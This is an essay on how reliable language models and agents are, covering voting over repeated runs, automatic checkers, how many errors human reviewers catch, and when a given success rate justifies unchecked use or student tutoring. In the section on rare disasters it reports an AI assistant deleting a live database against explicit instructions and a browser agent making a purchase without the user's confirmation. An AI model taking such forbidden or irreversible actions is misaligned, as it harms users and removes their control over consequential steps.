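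The experiment supports the idea that length affects strong and weak models differently. For the four strongest models, the variance in success rates was about 2.4 to 2.6 times as high among the longer tasks as among the shorter ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was only a quarter as high. Changes in average success rates explain most of this difference. The strong models' averages fell from over 90% to between 73% and 83%, which leaves more room for mixed results, while Llama's fell from 18% to 5%, so it almost always failed.

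Results on short tasks were also a poor guide to results on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B each solved about 75% of the shortest tasks, but Llama solved 55% of the longest and Qwen3 solved 34%. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 95%, but solved 67% of the longest, while three other models solved about 80%.

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each part. They calculate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 80% to the 93% it achieves on the shortest. But the whole task succeeds only if every part does. If a task has four parts and DeepSeek completes each with a probability of 93%, it completes all four only about 75% of the time, which is less than the 80% it achieves without splitting. Under a constant hazard, splitting alone changes nothing, because the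 parts' success probabilities multiply to that of the whole task. Splitting helps only if someone or something catches a failed part and has the agent redo it before the next part begins.

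## Can repeated runs, voting or checking make up for an unreliable model?

A user who needs a better success rate than a single run offers can run the task several times and combine the results. The simplest method, which researchers call self-consistency, is a majority vote that takes the most frequent answer. If a question has only two possible answers, a vote over five independent runs is right when at least three of them are right. The probability of this is

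10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Success probability of one run | Vote over 5 runs | Vote over 25 runs | Vote over 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 15% | 2% |

Voting raises the success rate on tasks that the model solves more than half the time and lowers it on tasks that it solves less than half the time. With enough votes, a fairly reliable model becomes very reliable, but a model that solves a task two times in five will almost never solve it. A five-run vote can stop as soon as one answer has three votes, which takes 3.6 runs on average when each run has an 80% chance of being correct.

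### Voting with many possible answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win a vote by being the most common, even without a majority. Suppose p is 0.3. If no two wrong runs ever give the same answer, a five-run vote with ties settled at random is right 54% of the time, and a 21-run vote 99% of the time. If all wrong runs give the same answer, these figures fall to 16% and 3%. To tell whether voting will help, a user therefore needs to know how often wrong runs agree, as well as p.

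*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this argument to explain an early success of voting. PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, solved 56.5% of the GSM8K word problems with one run per problem and 74.4% with a vote over 40 runs. Arithmetic slips can lead to many different wrong numbers, so voting suits this kind of problem.

Voting over more runs can make a right answer less likely on some questions, although the guide also states that accuracy keeps rising with the number of runs. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Some of these losses were slight, such as a fall from 5%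 to zero, but the largest was 47 percentage points. The overall scores still rose because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Both models were weak at this test, where guessing scores 25%.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with a single run at temperature zero, using even smaller models. Voting replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the prompts. In one combination of model and test, voting spoiled more answers than it corrected and scored three points lower than the single run.

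Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be the same more often. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured both effects in two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose written reasoning users can switch on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. But voting is most likely to fail on questions where fewer than half of the eight runs are right, and the share of such questions fell from 37% to 14% on average.

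These two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, voting over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors, both for four reasoning models and for four models without reasoning. On four other tests, it removed 16% of the errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to runs in which the model seemed more confident. In 280 combinations of method, model and test, this never produced a statistically significant improvement over a plain vote.

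Whether such gains justify the extra runs depends on how much harm an error would do. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500 problems with one run, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens. A second model chose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. Loo considers the extra runs wasteful, but they reduced the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, and three runs achieved three-quarters of that reduction. Because there were so few errors, part of the drop may be chance.

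### Voting across different models

Combining several models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Part of the shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

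In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found shared errors in two much stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 finance test items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. Some questions are harder for every model, which is enough to make errors coincide more often than chance. Whatever the cause, agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

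### When every run makes the same mistake

Repeating a task can't correct a misreading that occurs in every run. In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) ran three models five times each on ten SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from Astropy, an open-source library for astronomers. The results for each task show how much voting or checking could have achieved with those runs.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks right in at least 3 of 5 runs | Tasks right at least once |
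|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 40% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 0% | 20% |

The third column shows what a strict majority vote would achieve if repairs that do the same thing counted as the same answer, even when written differently. Recognising such repairs is hard in practice, because two correct programs seldom have identical text. The last column shows what a perfect checker could achieve.

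Voting would hardly have helped Claude, because it solved five tasks in every run and three in none. Those three account for 15 of its 21 failures, and Mehta attributes them to the same misinterpretation in every run. In one task, Astropy was silently converting one type of data to another, and the correct repair was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that it would be removed in future. GPT-5 made a similar mistake in all five runs. Llama, by far the weakest of the three models, removed the conversion in one run and passed the tests.

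Mehta concludes that consistency amplifies both right and wrong outcomes. The three models ranked in the same order for accuracy as for consistency, measured by how much the number of steps varied between runs. Within each model, however, tasks with steadier step counts did not have noticeably higher success rates. Ten tasks from one project are too few to rule out such a link. Mehta also judged alone, and without blinding, which failed runs showed a "consistent wrong interpretation".

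An extended version of the experiment used 50 tasks from five projects to test whether better prompting could prevent misreadings. A prompt meant to make the model interpret the task more carefully changed GPT-5's success rate from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. With another prompt, which directed the model towards the tests, GPT-5's rate was 44.0%. None of these differences was statistically significant. If a task fails the same way several times, adding missing information to the prompt or trying another model is more promising than another run.

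### Retrying until a checker accepts

A checker can find a right result even if most runs are wrong. Suppose that it accepts every right result and a share a of the wrong ones, and that the user reruns the task until it accepts one. Each run is then right and accepted with probability p, or wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. Otherwise the checker rejects it and the user tries again. The accepted result is therefore right with probability

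p / (p + (1 − p)a)

If a model is rerun until a checker accepts its result, the average number of runs is 1/(p + (1 − p)a), where p is the chance that a run is right and a is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong result. This assumes that runs are independent and that the checker accepts every right result. If p is 0.6 and a is 0.1, the accepted result is right 94% of the time, after an average of 1.6 runs. With the same p, a majority vote over five runs on a question with two possible answers is right only 68% of the time.

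| Success probability of one run | Accepted result right, a = 1% | a = 10% | a = 50% | Average runs, a = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 71% | 33% | 3.6 |
| 0.02 | 67% | 17% | 4% | 8.5 |

Allowing more retries makes it more likely that the user gets a result, but not that the accepted result is right. If the model can never solve the task, a checker that accepts 10% of wrong results (a = 10%) will still accept one after ten runs on average. Limiting the user to a few runs reduces this risk. Several rejections in a row also suggest that p is low, so a result that passes on the eighth attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on the first. If the checker wrongly rejects a share R of right results, the chance that a run is both right and accepted falls from p to p(1 − R), while the chance that it is wrong and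 accepted stays at (1 − p)a. The accepted result is then right with probability p(1 − R) / (p(1 − R) + (1 − p)a), and the user needs more runs on average.

The best checkers apply exact rules. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, and a solver can confirm that a timetable meets all its stated constraints. These programs almost never accept an answer that breaks the rules they check. Neither program checks whether the theorem or the constraints match what the user meant, so a misreading of the request can still get through.

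Software tests are less strict, because they detect only the faults they trigger. In the extended version of Mehta's experiment, using the official tests to pick from three runs would have raised Claude's success rate from 65% to 74% and GPT-5's from 44% to 58%. A programmer fixing a new fault doesn't have those tests, and existing tests may not cover it.

A second language model can check essays, explanations and other work that has no exact test, but it tends to miss errors on questions it couldn't answer itself. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Krumdick and colleagues in which experts graded 1,200 responses from language models. Models that judged answers without a reference solution agreed with the experts mainly on questions that the models could answer correctly themselves.

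If the same questions are hard for both models, the value of a is highest where p is lowest. A checker might accept 10% of wrong results on average but half of them on a task with a p of 0.2. An accepted result on that task would then be right only 33% of the time, compared with 71% if the average rate applied. A user choosing a checking model should therefore measure how many wrong results it accepts on hard tasks, not only on a typical mixture.

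A checking model that can replace answers, instead of only accepting or rejecting them, can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts corrected and spoiled answers separately, because overall accuracy shows only the difference between them. Programming agents can also make unnecessary changes. When Mehta gave four models code that had already been fixed, all four edited it in more than half of their runs.

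Retrying also requires that a rejected run has no lasting effect. An agent that sends emails or moves money has to work on a copy or wait for approval before it acts.

### Withholding an answer when runs disagree

A user who has no checker can accept the answers on which all runs agree and leave the rest to a person. On a question with two possible answers, if p is 0.8, three runs agree 52% of the time, and the unanimous answer is right in 98% of those cases. If p is 0.6, they agree 28% of the time and are right in 77% of those cases. If p is 0.4, they also agree 28% of the time, but the unanimous answer is usually wrong.

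Several 2026 experiments let us compare error rates before and after such a filter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 student testers, who ran each question 50 times on models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the answer to a question with the answers to three altered versions, for example with the options reordered or the text translated, and scored the agreement from 0 to 1.

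| Models and questions | Agreement required | Left unanswered | Wrong without the filter | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | 80% of 50 runs | 23% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, GPQA Diamond | 80% of 50 runs | 41% | 42% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 75% of about 64 runs | 70% | 63% | 47% |
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | Score of 0.8 over four versions | 10% | 8.7% | 5.8% |

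Agreement helped in every row, but never enough to make the accepted answers safe to use unchecked on questions of this difficulty. It was least useful for GPT-4.1, which gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on most questions, whether or not that answer was right. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that the model sometimes chose an option because of its position, so part of this agreement had little to do with knowledge. The testers didn't record which version of the model they used, but a smaller rerun with a known version gave a similar pattern.

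GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made far fewer errors, but 60% of those errors passed the filter. In more than three-quarters of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Requiring perfect agreement would have removed hardly any more errors. The filter also withheld correct answers, which made up about two-thirds of everything it withheld. A model's answers tend to vary more across rewordings than across reruns of the same wording, so repeating the original question would probably catch even fewer errors.

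An agent's runs can also be compared by the steps it took. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. On questions where a model's ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model. On questions where they followed four or more, it was 41% to 65%.

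*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, over 1,140 runs on 19 tasks, success was linked to whether an agent used the same tools in the same order across runs, but not to small differences in the inputs it gave them. A user comparing agent runs should therefore look at the sequence of tools before the exact text of each command.

A system can pass uncertain questions to another model instead of a person. Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, ran Microsoft's small Phi-4 model five times on each of 500 HotpotQA questions. If fewer than four of the five answers agreed, the question went to a second model, GPT-OSS 20B. This sent 11.8% of the questions to the second model and raised the score from 49.6% to 55.2%. Sending the same share at random gave 52.4%, so about half of the gain came from using disagreement to choose the questions and the rest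 from using a second model.

### Making one answer permanent

Deterministic decoding controls the sources of variation between runs, so repeated runs give the same answer, but it doesn't show whether that answer is right. If the model would otherwise solve a task 60% of the time, it now either always solves it or always fails. The method needs only one run per task, though that run is somewhat slower. It is useful if someone can check the result once and then reuse exactly the same prompt and settings. If nobody checks the result, a wrong answer recurs in every run, with no variation to suggest a problem.

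The answer that greedy decoding repeats may also differ from the one that would win a vote. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, while a vote counts final answers, and many different chains of reasoning may reach the same answer. Voting could therefore overturn correct greedy answers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, and it can also correct wrong ones.

Training can also make a model more consistent, as Milletarì and Kundu found with Qwen-3.8-27B. The developer does this training once, and each task afterwards needs only one run.

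Training that rewarded only agreement between runs would tend to act like a vote over a very large number of runs, and could make the most common answer permanent even where it is wrong. Rewarding correct answers avoids this, but developers then need a checker they can trust for the training tasks.

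## When is a moderate success rate too low for use without a human check?

Suppose a model solves a task 80% of the time, and neither voting nor an automatic check can raise that figure. The argument against using its results without a human check has four premises:

1. Some of the results will be wrong.
2. The user can't tell which ones.
3. A wrong result does harm when someone relies on it.
4. Nothing later in the process catches the error first.

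If all four are true, unsupervised use makes sense only when the success probability, p, is above a threshold that depends on how much harm an error does. An 80% success rate can therefore be more than enough for one use and far too low for another.

### How high is the threshold?

Let V be the gain from a right result and L the loss from an undetected wrong one, and let not using the model be worth zero. The average value of an unchecked run is then

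pV − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if

p > L / (V + L)

If an error does as much harm as a success does good, unchecked use is worthwhile only when the success rate p exceeds 50%. If an error does 19 times as much harm, p must exceed 95%. A model with p = 80% is worth using unchecked only if an error does less than four times as much harm as a success does good.

V and L are often hard to estimate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) instead calculates how long an error can take to fix before a tool stops saving time overall. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it still saves time overall as long as an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18/0.03).

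Now suppose that a person checks every result at a cost of c, catches a share d of the errors and discards those results. The average value becomes

pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

If a model is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), a correct answer is worth V = 1 and an uncaught error loses L = 19, the expected value per task without a check is 0.8 − 3.8 = −3.0. If a reviewer catches 95% of the errors (d = 0.95) and each review subtracts c = 0.2 from the value, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.19 − 0.2 = +0.41. The model is therefore worth using only with review, and only if the reviewer catches more than about 84% of the errors.

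A model that is good enough to use unchecked can still be more useful with a check. In this example, unchecked use has a net benefit once p exceeds 95%, but adding a check increases that benefit until p reaches about 98.9%.

### Whose success probability?

The p in these formulas is specific to the task at hand. A published average comes from other tasks, and progress on those may not carry over. Sun and Hansen found that improvements on general programming tests did not consistently appear in AL, the specialised language of Microsoft's business software. Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, had the best average in their fault-repair test, at 68.5%. For about half of the faults, its repair succeeded in all five runs.

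Even an average over the user's own tasks can mislead. Suppose a model solves half of them every time and the other half 90% of the time, for an average of 95%. If L is 19V, the model gains V on each task in the first half and loses an average of V on each task in the second. Using it for all the tasks therefore gains nothing overall, although using it only for the first half would be worthwhile. The average is also too favourable if errors do more harm on the tasks that the model fails more often.

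### Rare disasters need their own limit

Rabanser and colleagues mention two serious real-world failures. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The researchers exclude such violations from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well on average. On Princeton's tracker, the four most accurate agents broke a rule, such as the requirement to charge a customer the right amount, in about 1% to 6% of tasks. Most violations were of low or moderate severity.

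Like an average score, the threshold formula can obscure the risk of rare, large losses. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day, and one run in 100,000 causes a loss of 10,000V. This lowers the average value of a run by only 0.1V, so the agent may still meet the threshold. But the chance of at least one such loss within a year is 97%, and a small company might not survive it.

To keep that chance to 1% a year, severe failures would have to occur in fewer than about one in 36 million runs. Showing this by testing would take about 110 million runs without a severe failure. A company in this position has to limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it deletes data or makes a large payment.

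### People make mistakes too

Setting the value of not using the model at zero assumes that the work can be left undone. Often a person would do it instead, and may also get it wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. If a person succeeds with probability h and costs w more per task than the model, the model is the better choice when

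p > h − w / (V + L)

With L at 19V and w at 0.4V, having a person available who is right 99% of the time raises the threshold for using the model from 95% to 97%. If the person is right only 90% of the time and the task has to be done, the threshold falls to 88%. Requiring 95% would then mean choosing the person over a model that is right between 88% and 95% of the time, even though the model would be the better option.

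A fair comparison between a model and a person includes the review that the person's work receives. If a person is right 95% of the time and a colleague catches 80% of the errors, 1% of the results are wrong and undetected. A model that is right 97% of the time makes fewer errors than the person, but if nobody reviews its work, 3% of its results are wrong and undetected, three times as many.

### Can people tell which results are wrong?

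Users can discard a result that is obviously wrong, such as a program that won't start, but some errors look like good work. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two assistants. The questions were deliberately hard, and the assistant was told to argue its side, so these figures don't measure how often people accept ordinary mistakes. But they suggest that users learn little from experience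 with a model if they never find out which results were wrong.

People may also become less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy only partly restored them.

Reviewers whose job is to find errors also miss many of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to have a coding agent write short functions. Some of the agent's code contained a fault that passed the supplied checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. They checked further in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or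 asking the agent to check its own work. One function ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill, a fault that neither step would necessarily reveal. In 79% of the misses, the programmer was highly confident that the code met the requirements.

Two experiments in other fields gave similar results. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one doctor corrected all four, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos. They noticed 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

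In these experiments, reviewers caught 33% to 44% of errors, which is d. The figure is probably higher for all of a model's errors, because the researchers planted these ones, and those in the programming experiment gave no outward sign. When the supplied checks failed visibly, the programmers readily found the fault. Detection also varied between tasks, from 8% to 75%. Still, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors adds little protection. The table shows how large L can be, in multiples of V, before using the model stops being worthwhile, if the check costs 0.2V.

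| Success probability | No check | Reviewer catches 40% | Reviewer catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | 12 | 140 |
| 95% | 19 | 25 | 300 |
| 99% | 99 | 132 | 1,580 |

People can also notice an error without correcting it. The experts in *EduPanel* seldom changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food-aid payments, cases that the AI flags get no further ordinary review. If a person handles a flag badly, the error goes through, whereas ordinary review might still find an error that the AI missed.

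### A better model can get a worse check

A reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research finding that human monitors miss more signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. If p is 80% and a reviewer catches 95% of the errors, 1% of all results are wrong and undetected. If p rises to 95% and the reviewer then catches only 60% of the errors, that figure doubles to 2%.

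Dissanayake and colleagues saw a possible sign of this within a single session. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Lijo models how checking time should depend on a language model's error rate, assuming that a reviewer who looks for v minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−v/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer needs about 15 minutes to catch 95% of errors. Under this assumption, someone who weighs checking time against the harm from errors checks less as the language model improves. The work gets faster, but the share of outputs with an undetected error stays the same until the language model is good enough to use without a check.

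Someone who overestimates a model's reliability checks its work too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which compared financial briefs with company filings. In one set, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when it was given the true error rate, but when its instructions gave a rate of 3%, it usually checked nothing and missed three-quarters of the errors. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. Human reviewers may respond differently, but they also have to decide how much to check, and a provider's published success rate could affect that decision.

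A person who sees a model's wrong answer first may do worse than one who works alone. Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 were faster but right only 60% to 71% of the time, depending on whether they had received guidance on using it. The time saved outweighed the extra errors only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to fix.

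Training in AI doesn't stop people from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. Experience helps more than training, but not enough. In an older experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists rated about 80% of breast scans correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced readers and 46% for very experienced ones.

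Changes to the review process have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a clearer display of what an agent had done and assumed. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, reviewers who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, perhaps because each flag meant more work. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors. An organisation can measure d for its own reviewers by planting known errors in their work, which may also keep them alert. An automatic checker can add to what people find. In Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the best AI system caught 71 of 100 errors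 planted in psychology papers, though the test did not count false alarms.

### What does checking cost?

Careful review takes time. In the programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A higher d therefore usually means a higher c, so it may be hard to achieve the favourable example above, in which a check with a low c catches 95% of errors.

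For some work, checking a result takes a large share of the time needed to do the task. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. As Lijo points out, an expert who reviews every draft would therefore work only 3.6 times as fast as without the model, even if every draft were perfect. If the expert redoes each unusable draft from scratch, the model saves time only when more than 28% of the drafts are usable (113.5 minutes of drafting and review, divided by 404).

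When the task is short, checking the output can take up most of the time saved. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. In the study *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, described in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), found that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work.

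The number of results to check also matters. One software team quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) had six reviewers for 30 code submissions a day. If reviewers can't keep up, they have to check less carefully or let work wait.

Sending only doubtful results to a person reduces the amount of human review, but how much depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

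A human check sometimes takes more time than it saves. Claude Haiku 5.5 prepared 140 of Lijo's financial briefs without an error. Lijo assumed that a full check took 27 minutes and an undetected error wasted 600 minutes, so checking every brief would save time only if more than 4.5% of them were wrong. If the 140 briefs are treated as independent, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.1%. However, someone had to check all 140 to establish this, and a task with higher stakes would need a longer error-free record.

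### When is a moderate success rate enough?

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between assistance, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, and automation, where the output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable for automation. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants that were still far from reliable, because a poor suggestion does little harm if the programmer rejects it.

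A model that is often wrong can still help with drafting if the writer would read and revise the text anyway. Lijo cites a 2023 experiment in which people with AI help finished writing tasks in 40% less time and received 18% higher grades. On GDPval, graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work only 39% of the time, but this is above the 28% threshold. If the expert used just the preferred drafts and redid the rest, the model would still save about 11% of the expert's time.

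Assistance can also improve accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check court files when a defendant has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with the tool were more accurate than those without and took 24% to 34% less time. In a randomised trial described in Mitchell's *Better Together* (2025), doctors with a chatbot did better on patient-care tasks than doctors without one, though they spent longer on each case. These results are compatible with the experiments with planted errors, which measured what happens when the AI is wrong. The benefits of assistance depend on results over all cases, including the many where the AI is right.

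The people who gain most from assistance may be the least able to check it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people, respectively.

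Code with good tests is another favourable case. The tests catch many errors with little effort, which raises d, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version if a fault gets through, which lowers L. The same success rate would be much riskier for a program that sends payments, because correcting an error later may not recover the money.

A model can be useful for suggesting ideas at an even lower success rate, since the user loses only the time needed to reject a bad suggestion. If a fraction p of suggestions are good, each good one saves V minutes, and judging any suggestion takes r minutes, the user saves time on average when pV > r. If one suggestion in 20 is good and each good one saves an hour, the average saving is three minutes per suggestion before subtracting the time spent judging it. That is worthwhile if judging takes one minute, but not if it takes ten.

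## Are language models reliable enough to tutor or grade students unsupervised?

When a student studies alone with a language model, only the student can catch its mistakes. But students who need an explanation seldom know the subject well enough to tell when it is wrong. Reviewers in the experiments described above, many of them professionals, caught 33% to 44% of planted errors, and learners seem to catch far fewer.

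### How many errors do learners notice?

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics, and deliberately included certain factual errors in what it taught. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook and search the web. Every response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid participants a small bonus for using it.

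Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them, but the lower scores suggest that most errors harmed learning.

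Many participants checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is little help to someone new to the topic. Others trusted the chatbot over their own knowledge. Errors did more harm to participants with less prior knowledge, and participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

Some kinds of error are also easier to notice than others. A student whose answer of €0.30 is marked wrong because the answer key lists 30 cents will probably see what happened, but a fluent, wrong explanation of a concept is much harder to notice. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, makes this distinction and treats such explanations as the greater long-term concern.

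In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, learners received maths feedback in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the content was wrong. Those whose feedback was entirely wrong still learned more than learners who got no feedback. They also spent longer on the task and were more confused, and the researchers suggest that they learned by working out what was wrong. The study's summary lists no such gain for the 50% group. Errors may be easier to notice in feedback that is always wrong than in feedback that is usually right, so the result gives little reason to trust a tutor with a 90% success rate.

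*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students in a Boston University course in statics, the study of forces on objects at rest. At the end of the semester, 84.2% of respondents agreed that they could evaluate whether an AI-generated solution was correct, as reported in *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), but nobody tested whether they could. These students may be better judges than the statistics learners because they had spent months on the subject, but the two results together are a reason not to rely on such confidence alone.

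The survey also asked how students check the AI's answers. About 30% said they solved the problem again themselves. About 26% followed the AI's own steps, which is a weak check when the explanation is coherent but starts from a wrong assumption. The share who checked little, or only sometimes, rose from 5% to 12% over the semester. At the start of the course, weaker students used AI more. In the bottom quarter, 14 of 22 students used it for mechanics every week, while 10 of 24 in the top quarter had never used it for mechanics.

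Weaker students may also get worse answers. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) 24x7 Tutor* (Nikolic, Vu and colleagues, 2026), experienced tutors played students in sessions with ChatGPT and three related tools from 2024. In the pilot study, ChatGPT-4 made fewer errors when the student answered its questions correctly, so in the main study the tutors played both an average student, who was right half the time, and a struggling one, who was always wrong. The tools did well in electrical engineering and mathematics and less well in mechanical engineering, with frequent minor inaccuracies. The tutors ran each session only once, for at least 20 minutes, so the scores don't show how much a repeat would have differed.

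If the pilot result holds for newer models, a tutor's chance of success depends partly on the student. Suppose a strong student gets answers with errors 5% of the time and notices 40% of those errors, while a weak student gets them 10% of the time and notices 15%. Then 3% of answers would mislead the strong student and 8.5% would mislead the weak one.

### One year of thermodynamics

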